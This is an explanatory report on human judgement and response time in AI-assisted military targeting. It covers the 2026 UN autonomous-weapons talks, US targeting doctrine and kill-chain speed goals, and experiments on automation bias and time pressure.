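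The Washington Post reported on 26 September that US and Russian diplomats had forced many of the deletions during nearly 15 hours of closed talks on the last day. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a summary of the Post's report by the Indian news agency IANS, says that each delegation brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number from many other countries. *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, by the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom, adds from the same report that smaller delegations could not keep up with the pace of the amendments.

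Besides the cuts for which Washington and Moscow were responsible, the chair made one himself the day before, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September. He removed a paragraph from the December draft under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" would weaken duties that already exist. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the removal.

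For weapons that act in seconds, predictability is the most serious deletion. A supervisor with time to step in can make up for some odd behaviour by the weapon. Otherwise, the only human judgement is the forecast someone made when switching it on, which is only as good as the weapon is predictable. The ICRC (2026) had argued in August that the paragraph on predictability and reliability, together with the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing law against indiscriminate attacks into practical terms. If so, the legal duty remains, but engineers and commanders have less guidance on how to meet it.

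According to the Post, the two delegations also removed a provision requiring people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The closest provision in the December draft was less specific. It required a person to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A duty to review every target would have prohibited all automatic engagement, including in missile defence, so either a later draft went much further or the Post was describing a looser requirement.

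The order of the words also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel preferred the new order because, it said, the old one could easily be read as meaning ongoing human control over the weapon. Greece accepted the new order on the understanding that humans exercise the control. Britain argued that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls needed. Delegations agreed on the phrase while holding different views of what it meant, which will matter if anybody tries to apply it to a supervisor who has 5 seconds to decide.

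According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the text does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised.

At the same meeting, the chair explained that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. An air defence system with an automatic mode would therefore seem to qualify even when its crew fires every shot by hand. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a class of objects from which the weapon chooses, much as the Pentagon's directive distinguishes between a specific target group and a type of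 target. Preset rules for automatic defence nearly always describe a class of objects.

### An instrument by 2028

The parties to the convention met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties with a vote, more than half of all parties, but decisions required consensus, so a majority was not enough. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting treaty negotiations but did not get them, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

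The conference instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution the month before.

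Whether the text will be legally binding is undecided, and this will probably affect its wording. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin of Reuters in September that the American position had hardened over six months and that the United States preferred something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Türkiye had already said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Governments that expect guidelines may accept stricter limits on duration or area than they would in a treaty, but guidelines would not oblige anyone to follow those limits.

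States that want a treaty could also write one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could adopt the limits that Russia and the United States resisted, including a minimum time to intervene if they could agree on one. The countries with the largest arsenals of automatic weapons would probably not sign.

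## Have armed forces set a number for an acceptable response time?

Armed forces publish figures for how fast their equipment works and how fast they want to attack, but no public document appears to set a minimum time for a person to think before a weapon fires.

Figures for equipment usually describe what a system has achieved, not what the buyer demanded. Rapier's 6 seconds from detection to launch is one example. In October 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1323* reported that AI in Delta, the software Ukraine uses to manage the battlefield, detected enemy equipment in 2.2 seconds on average, with 70% accuracy for unique units. If that means three in ten identifications are wrong, somebody has to catch the mistakes, which takes much longer than 2.2 seconds. Buyers presumably write required reaction times into contracts and specifications, but few of these documents are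 public.

Goals for the speed of attack are easier to find because generals announce them. Knowing how the United States chooses its targets helps explain what such a goal includes.

### Planned targets and fleeting ones

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest publicly available edition of American targeting doctrine, divides targeting into two categories by timing. In deliberate targeting, staff plan attacks on known targets. In dynamic targeting, they deal, usually within the current 24 hours, with targets that appear unexpectedly or that they did not select in time for the current plan. Deliberately planning a day's air sorties has taken 72 hours for decades, according to *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

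A bridge that aircraft are scheduled to bomb on Thursday is a deliberate target, while a column of trucks that a drone happens to spot that morning is a dynamic one. Some targets fall in between, such as a mobile missile launcher that staff know the enemy has and plan how to attack before a sensor finds it. People can decide on the attack in all three cases, so dynamic targeting does not mean that weapons fire automatically.

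The doctrine also has a category called time-sensitive targets. These either pose a danger to friendly forces or civilians, now or soon, or offer a valuable but brief opportunity. Only the commander of the whole joint force can put a target in this category, and staff must plan for it in advance. Examples include a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force and an enemy leader whose location has just become known.

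The doctrine does not define "time-sensitive" in seconds or minutes. The two examples also have different deadlines. People may die if the force is too slow to stop the ship, while a delay in attacking the leader loses a chance that may or may not come again.

Staff attack fleeting targets in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect them, while fixing a target's location, to estimate how long it will remain vulnerable, and to update the estimate as they track it. None of the steps includes estimating how long people need to judge the target.

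### Which checks get shorter

| Check | With time to plan | When time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the target | Required before the attack | Still required |
| Studying the target | Analysts vet it and add it to a target list | Same general standard, but often less detail |
| Estimating harm to civilians | Planners estimate it when they choose a weapon | Still required, but the commander may accept more risk |
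| Checking the law and the rules of engagement | Staff check compliance, with advice from lawyers | Still required before approval |
| Approving the attack | The joint force commander or a delegate approves a ranked list | A lower headquarters may decide after less coordination |

On paper, the force still makes all of these checks, but it does several at once, with less information and fewer people. Operations staff check a fleeting target against the law and the rules of engagement, and none of the six steps is assigned to a lawyer. How much legal advice the staff get probably depends on whether a lawyer is present.

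Approval is the step that can be shortened the most. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving authority to the command post that has the best information and a direct link to the crew. If one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may carry out nearly the whole sequence with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". This is quick, but there may be nobody else to notice if the crew makes a mistake, such as identifying a bus as a launcher.

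The acceptable risk to civilians can also change. In a major war, a commander may accept more risk to civilians and friendly troops to hit weapons of mass destruction sooner. In a limited operation, the same risk may require slower, more detailed coordination. Under the doctrine, commanders should weigh the danger of leaving the target alone against the danger of hitting the wrong people, and make as many decisions as possible beforehand. This advice is sensible for a missile launcher that staff have studied for months, but less useful for an unexpected target.

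### Single-digit minutes

In February 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, set a goal of "single-digit minutes" from the order to scan an area to bombs hitting the target. The process had sometimes taken as little as 12 minutes in the Kosovo war the year before, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). A U-2 spy plane over Kosovo sent its pictures to California for analysis, and the results went to a command centre in Italy, where officers decided whether to strike.

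The goal was a response to a failure in the 1991 Gulf War. *Compressing the Kill Chain* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) recounts how Iraqi crews launched Scud missiles and drove away before American aircraft could find them. In such cases, aircraft must strike before the launcher is hidden again.

Accounts differ on what the goal measured. *From Sensor to Shooter*, a 2002 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes it as 10 minutes or less from when a sensor spots the target until a shooter locks on to it. That version leaves out the search before the sighting and the bomb's flight afterwards, so a squadron could meet it and still miss the goal Jumper had announced two years earlier.

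Much of the delay had little to do with judgement. In 2003 Major General Daniel Leaf described two training flights to the magazine. British Harrier pilots took about 10 minutes to find a target from spoken directions ("Do you see this bridge?"). F-16 pilots who received the details over a simple data link found a similar target and attacked it in under a minute. Getting a location slowly over the radio doesn't help a pilot judge the target, so saving those nine minutes did not make the judgement worse.

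Other delays were harder to remove. Leaf pointed out that if an aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link can make it attack within nine minutes. In the Kosovo war, approving a target took 14 days on average, because more than a dozen countries had a say. The magazine called this a nightmare, and Leaf wanted as much as possible settled before take-off. But governments spent some of those 14 days deciding whether they wanted to bomb the target, which is the kind of judgement a person is supposed to exercise. Jumper hoped automation would shorten this part too, by quickly answering political leaders' questions about harm to civilians.

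### Twenty seconds at Yuma

By 2020 the US Army was discussing response times in seconds. Its *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (2020) quotes General John Murray, who led the command responsible for new equipment, as saying that tens of minutes had probably been acceptable in the Iraq wars. He thought a war with Russia or China would be different. Project Convergence, a series of demonstrations meant to connect the army's sensors and weapons, began that year at Yuma, Arizona.

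The best-known claim from Yuma is that the army cut its sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army’s futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) defines this as the time from collecting the sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage, and says it depended on the quality of the network and the number of links. Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* reports that Murray used a later endpoint, claiming "some success" in getting from detection to artillery opening fire in under 20 seconds. Another account from the U.S. Army says the time it took to return data to a soldier fell from almost 20 minutes to 32 seconds. These claims measure different intervals, so they could all be true.

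In one demonstration, satellites photographed the area and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state. A program called Prometheus picked out targets, and another, Firestorm, recommended a weapon. Operators approved the recommendation, and a cannon fired at a target 40 km away. An official acknowledged Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm the targets it had picked. Murray called the equipment "very immature technologies" and said people were rewriting software every night to fix problems. The demonstration shows that the connection can be fast when engineers are on hand and nobody is jamming the network.

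Brigadier General Ross Coffman told reporters that a human had approved the targets, but C4ISRNET does not report how long that took. A goal for total response time limits the human decision to the seconds that the equipment leaves. If the equipment took 15 of the 20 seconds, the operator had 5. If a faster network then cut the equipment's time to 5 seconds, the army could give the operator 15, or it could keep the operator at 5 and announce a 10-second kill chain.

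In this case, the army could have given the operator a little more time and still kept most of the gain in speed. By the simple formula used earlier for rockets, a shell takes about 90 seconds to fly 40 km. Cutting the response time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds reduces the total time until impact from about 21 and a half minutes to just under 2. If the operator spent another minute looking at the target, the total would still be under 3 minutes, and the army would keep about 95% of the time it had saved. Some launchers might escape during that minute, but most trucks, guns and command posts would not.

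Officers at the demonstration were more ambitious. Brigadier General Walter Rugen spoke of refining kill chains to "seconds – not minutes, not hours", according to the U.S. Army's *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes*.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Britain unveiled Asgard, a network that uses AI to find targets and suggest weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence announced it in *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, and Janes, a defence publisher, reported on a media presentation. *AI warfare is here* (CBS News, 2026) includes a figure that an American officer gave in May 2026 from an exercise in Morocco. Ukraine's figures come from two interviews about Delta, one in Méheut and Konovalova's New York Times report *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (2026) and one in Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital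 war tool cut the time between finding and striking*.

| Who gave the figure | What they timed | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the British Army | "To see, decide, and strike" | Hours | Minutes |
| Senior British officer | The "digital targeting chain" | Hours or days | Seconds or minutes |
| US lieutenant colonel in Morocco | A decision in one drill | Two or three hours | Three minutes |
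| Chief of staff of a Ukrainian battalion | From a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | Three to five minutes |
| Ukraine's deputy defence minister | From detecting a target to relaying the data for a strike | Up to 72 hours | Minutes |

The Ukrainian battalion's figure is the most useful because it has a clear start and end and comes from a unit at war, but it is still one officer's estimate for artillery. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, a summary of the Times report, turned it into a general claim about how long Delta takes to deliver a drone strike. The British figures are too vague to compare, since "seconds or minutes" could mean 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

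Ukraine has had strong reason to shoot quickly since 2022, so three to five minutes is probably a better guide to what armies can do in war than the 20 seconds at Yuma. An ordinary American unit may be slower still. A soldier from the 82nd Airborne Division describes in War on the Rocks' *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade* how paratroopers watched drone video, wrote coordinates in notebooks and passed them on by voice through several command posts. The brigade spent about 3,500 hours trying to connect its systems before and during its deployment for the 2026 war with Iran, but the resulting process was only partly digital and too slow for combat. The soldier warns that the brigade may not be typical, and that other divisions did better with more engineers and money.

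Some goals specify a number of targets instead of a time. In February 2026 Brigadier General Steven Carpenter said the US Army needed to develop, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours in a European war. According to Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026), he said the number was meant to assert dominance, not just match the enemy. Colonel Jeffrey Pickler called that volume "beyond the human scope" and said the answer was AI and automation.

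A volume of 1,500 targets a day does not mean that a person would have too little time to approve each one, because an army with enough people could divide the work. A single officer approving them all would have 58 seconds for each, which would be hopeless, but ten officers working in parallel would have more than nine minutes. Spending 20 minutes on every target would take 500 hours of work a day, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. Pickler has a stronger case about sifting the sensor data, where the volume is far greater and software can discard most of it.

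Other announcements give no number. *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026), an army video about an artillery exercise in Kentucky, describes AI that will "drastically shorten" sensor-to-shooter time while a soldier always makes the final decision. The video's description gives no figure for the time saved or for how much of the remaining time is left for the soldier's decision.

Many of these goals are also relative to the enemy's speed. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Méheut and Konovalova that whichever side decides faster will have the advantage. That is plausible when both sides are hunting each other's guns, but it means no speed is ever fast enough, since the enemy can always get faster. A goal based on how long a target stays in view avoids this problem, because the attack only has to arrive before the target leaves.

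### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, and has published neither version. The April revision has a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed the text, the chapter describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter's passage on completely autonomous systems cites both adversaries' progress in AI and the speed of future warfare.

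The passages that Bloomberg quotes do not define what counts as an action. If AI points a drone's camera at a suspicious truck, a person can still decide whether to attack, but if AI starts the attack, the person monitoring it can only intervene while there is still time. The passages also give no estimate of how fast future warfare will be.

The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply them. An appendix on earlier efforts to automate targeting states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use.

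The revision also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. The revision appeared a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, though it is unclear whether the text reflects lessons from that war. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent such mistakes. Software could, for instance, compare a planned target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. This would use a computer's speed to add a check, which would work best if the person had time to look into the warning.

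The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The Joint Staff said the revision came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and a forecast of future threats. The Pentagon's statement describes current practice and the disputed chapter describes a possible future, so they could both be accurate. The Pentagon did not explain in its reply how it would decide that this future had arrived. The doctrine does not authorise a new weapon, since Directive 3000.09 still governs which autonomous weapons need senior approval.

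### A minimum time for judgement

Directive 3000.09, the UN draft of December 2025 and the 2018 doctrine's chapters on the targeting cycle set no minimum number of seconds for a person to decide. Naval officers in the Red Sea had 9 to 20 seconds, and press reports describe soldiers in Gaza making 20-second checks, but no one set either figure as a minimum.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, comes closest to addressing this question. Its author asks what standard a commander must meet when AI has recommended a strike and the whole process takes less than 90 seconds. The author finds no answer in published Australian doctrine. The 90 seconds is a forecast of how quickly attacks will proceed, not a rule about how long a commander should take.

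Armed forces have repeatedly announced speed goals for more than 25 years, but none seems to have announced a minimum time to take before firing. A minimum may still exist, because most rules of engagement are secret, as are the detailed settings for Aegis and Patriot. A captain could also easily tell a crew to watch an unknown aircraft for at least 30 seconds before firing.

Armed forces have good reason not to set one minimum response time for all situations. A crew with 11 seconds to stop a missile cannot wait 30 seconds, and an operator who does wait 30 seconds may not use them to think. The time people need also varies with the task.

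These objections are weaker for attacks on targets that are not about to harm anyone. For example, an army could require at least two minutes of human review before striking a building, and let a commander shorten it only by recording why the target could not wait. This would give operators time to judge the target, even if some did not use it. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats compressed decisions as a source of friction in targeting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI may pick targets faster than people can verify them. To choose a sensible minimum, an army would first have to measure how long its people take to judge a target well.

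## What can a person judge in seconds or minutes?

Armed forces have published little about how long their people take to judge a target well. Psychologists have timed many other tasks, which take from a quarter of a second to many minutes, depending mostly on how much the person has to work out.

### Reacting, comparing and judging

A person who only has to press a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second. Choosing among known responses takes slightly longer. In laboratory tests, each doubling of the number of options typically adds a tenth or two of a second, so a practised operator can press the right one of eight buttons in under a second. An operator who only has to block a shot can respond in times like these, but one who must first identify the aircraft needs far longer.

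When nobody hurries them, people usually take 5 to 6 seconds to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). In one earlier experiment that the paper cites, people were right about 60% of the time, little better than guessing, when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time when they appeared for 2 seconds. Removing the time limit did not improve accuracy further. In another experiment, however, both novices and professional examiners did worse with 2 seconds than with 30.

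A viewer shown a pair of photographs has most of the information needed, but the crew watching the neutral jet in the earlier example has to judge what its pilot intends, which they can't tell from a radar track alone. Someone has to check the airline routes, call the pilot and wait for a reply or for the jet's next turn, and some of that time doesn't depend on how fast the crew thinks. Researchers mostly avoid judgements like this in experiments because they need a task with a known right answer to count mistakes.

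### How people use a machine's advice

In a modern control room, software has often labelled an object before anyone looks at it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such a label more than its accuracy warrants. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the software gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

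In the mid-2000s the American engineer Mary Cummings studied automation bias with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators became significantly less accurate when the computer recommended a wrong solution for them to approve, according to *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018). The software was much simpler than today's AI, so the size of the effect may have changed.

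Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Each person practised on five aircraft and then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, after the person answered, an AI program or a human analyst offered an opinion, right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People did so 23% of the time. After AI advice, the rate was about 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

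Switching was sometimes reasonable, though. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, so many had little reason to trust their own first answer. The harder rounds had a shorter time limit but also hid more of the aircraft, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of the time limit.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of the same test, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original 2022 survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives about an 8% chance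 that a cadet would follow it and 18% for a member of the public. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, but they were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for that.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may be too high. They say that the AI contradicted the person's first answer in these trials, but the trial totals, 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. If the totals include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, many of the "rejections" were people keeping a correct answer.

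*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in a simulated drone strike. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory group of 135 and 67% of the time in an online group of 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online.

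These participants could take as long as they liked to answer. But the task tested their memory of a symbol they had seen only briefly, and thinking longer could not give them another look at it. The participants were students and members of the public, not soldiers.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

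The cadets resisted wrong advice far better than even the experienced radiologists. One likely reason is that the cadets could compare three features of the aircraft with a guide, while radiologists have to interpret a mammogram. If so, automation bias will be worst when an object is ambiguous, which is when a commander most wants a person's opinion.

### What hurry changes

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a study from Cummings's laboratory, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had planners match missiles to missions and changed the time requirements towards the end. They expected the planners to rely more on the software to cope with the extra work.

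Hua and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2025 with faces instead of missiles. They showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw the output of simulated software that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their answer. They changed it in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second look.

The published averages imply that people working alone were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10. With the software's help, the figures were 77.6% and 79.8%, so good advice offset most of the effect of haste. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell from its initial level by 44% after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. This suggests haste made people worse at catching errors, but the software made only two errors at each viewing time, and the difference was not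 statistically significant.

People using the software did worse at every speed than the software would have done alone. They missed many of its rare errors and overruled some of its correct answers. A force that relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes therefore needs to test whether the person catches them.

The order in which people see things matters too. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, summarises experiments in which people were more likely to stick with whatever came first when they were hurried, whether that was the AI's recommendation or a decision they had made before seeing its advice. In the face experiment, however, people switched more after a shorter look, perhaps because only the looking was timed and they could then think for as long as they wished.

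A ship's crew could apply this by hiding the software's label until the operator has recorded an independent identification, but that would take longer. In another experiment summarised in the medical study, hurried people answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the recommendation first.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on how people use AI advice, longer deliberation was associated with rejecting more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones. This is a correlation, so the extra time may not have been the cause. Higher stakes did not make participants more careful, and if anything participants deferred more to wrong advice.

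### Attack plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force's DASH trials in 2025 compared people and AI at a longer task, planning how to attack a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that in the second trial, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about 8 seconds. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked.

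The U.S. Department of War says that the software was about as accurate as the people. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute checking each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that Major General Robert Claude was more measured than the press release and said that a human still had to decide whether a plan was right.

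The people did worse in the third trial. According to Nellis Air Force Base, they took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable, while the best AI system took under a minute and 97% of its plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario, and that the AI result came from the best of several tools.

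Both trials timed how long it took to write plans but did not time a commander's decision to approve one. As at Yuma, a commander could use some of the time saved for checking and still attack much sooner.

### Consent and veto

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. The difference hardly matters when the crew has plenty of time, but it determines whether Patriot fires at an object that the crew has not finished judging.

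Suppose 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft approach a ship at different times, and the software labels all of them hostile. The crew is right about nine out of ten of the objects it has time to judge. The table shows how many missiles and aircraft the ship would fire at if the crew had time to judge only half of each group, and if it had time to judge them all.

| | Missiles fired at | Friendly aircraft fired at |
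|---|---|---|
| Consent, half judged in time | 45 | 5 |
| Veto, half judged in time | 95 | 55 |
| Either mode, all judged in time | 90 | 10 |

When operators have less time to decide, a weapon that fires only with their consent lets more missiles through, and a weapon that fires unless they veto it fires at more friendly aircraft. With no time to decide, the first would never fire and the second would fire at everything. The better choice depends on what is likely to be in the sky, which a commander can often estimate hours beforehand.

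The calculation assumes that crews judge equally well in both modes, but the modes make different demands on them. Consent requires the operator to attend to every engagement, and under a heavy raid the operator may start approving whatever appears. A veto requires action only when something is wrong, but the operator has to notice the problem without a prompt. Automation bias does harm in both modes, because an operator who trusts a false label will approve the shot when consent is required and fail to veto it when it is not.

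### After hours of waiting

An air defence crew may wait all day before it has to make a judgement, whereas laboratory participants know that the next trial is about to start. In 2004, after Patriot missiles had shot down friendly aircraft, the general in charge of the army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

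Hawley argues that people are very poor at monitoring a system. They can't stay fully alert for long when nothing unusual happens. They also lose track of the situation, so they are slower to notice a problem and need longer to take back control. Suppose a fresh operator needs 8 seconds to judge a track, and one who has been watching a quiet screen needs 6 more to catch up. The illustrative ship has 11 seconds to respond to a supersonic missile, which is enough for the first operator but not for the second, who needs 14.

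Hawley concludes that reliable supervision of a complex automated weapon is "an unreasonable performance expectation". He adds that an automatic weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even with someone at the controls. After 2003 the army taught crews to question Patriot's labels. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, the army had not lengthened training much and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

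He still favours a high level of automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because operators who interfere too much could stop the system from coping.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, found that fatigue made operators more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator may therefore feel ready to fire when a second look would help. The study also found that automatic cues did not help operators detect more threats while they were alert, but performance with the cues held up as they tired.

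### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who wrote his guidelines as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, separates fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. Fast thinking settles on one explanation and ignores what is missing. An observer might take people loading rakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles, or see a hostile gunman where a farmer is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey ranks control over weapons by how much room it leaves for deliberation:

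1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without a person.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and would accept level 2 if people have enough time and attention to deliberate. He rejects approval at level 3 because of automation bias, citing Cummings. He objects to the veto at level 4 partly on legal grounds, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody acts, which undermines the presumption that protects civilians.

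Sharkey's case against a short veto is strong for attacks on people or in towns. But he goes further than the evidence in rejecting approval altogether, since the West Point cadets usually resisted wrong advice that they could check. An officer who studies a proposed target for ten minutes before approving it may deliberate more than one who picks from a list in 20 seconds, although Sharkey ranks the second as a higher level of human control.

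The levels would also rule out automatic missile defence if they applied everywhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt them by making the required level depend on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it performs its task. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes time, geography and discernment as three tests of meaningful human control. Sharkey's own list of necessary conditions includes "sufficient time for deliberation", but gives no number of seconds or minutes.

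### When quick judgement is good enough

Quick judgements can be sound. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire and did the first thing that seemed likely to work, often within a minute. Experienced radar operators may also recognise a missile from its speed and height before they can explain why, and making them wait would gain little.

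Quick recognition is most reliable when situations repeat and people soon learn whether they were right. Fire commanders get that feedback often, but air defence crews seldom face a real attack, so most of their experience has to come from training. Hawley found that before 2003 this training relied too much on "rote drills", and he recommends difficult, unfamiliar cases instead. Without them, a crew that can recognise a routine missile in two seconds may mistake a friendly jet for one just as quickly.

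More information doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. He had been fighting for twenty hours when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters. He authorised fire at the wrong location, and two people on his own side were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have flagged a contradiction, but he still wants people to make the decision in close ground combat, where intentions are hard to read. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in emptier settings, such as high altitude or the open ocean.

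### How short is too short?

In less than a second, a person can carry out a decision already made but can't weigh a new one. With several seconds, an alert and practised person can compare a clear image with a known pattern, though the error rates in these experiments would be alarming if the person were firing a weapon. No experiment described here measured how people judge what a pilot intends or whether an attack would harm too many civilians, so the findings don't give a minimum time for those decisions. A rule requiring 20 seconds or two minutes would be a policy choice.

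An army could measure how much time its own crews need to make a decision. It could replay recorded tracks, interrupt operators after different lengths of time and ask for a decision. Some of the software's labels should be wrong, and some tests should begin several hours into a quiet watch. Suppose crews were right 70% of the time after 5 seconds, 85% after 15, 90% after 40 and 91% after two minutes. Forty seconds would be a sensible minimum for that task, since waiting for two minutes would add little accuracy.

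The result would differ for another task or a less experienced crew, and commanders would still have to decide whether to accept being wrong one time in ten. They would also have to specify what the operator does in the 40 seconds, such as identifying the object before seeing the software's label. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time and still usually changed their answer when a robot disagreed at random.

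## What happened when people or machines had only seconds or minutes?

Real incidents provide the best evidence about judgements that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as what a pilot intends. Most of the well-documented cases are disasters, because armed forces seldom publish an investigation unless something has gone badly wrong. The useful question about each is whether more time, a different operating mode or better identification would have changed the outcome.

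### The ship that did not fire

On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit the ship, which never fired a shot, and 37 sailors died. The United States was not at war with Iraq, which called the attack a mistake.

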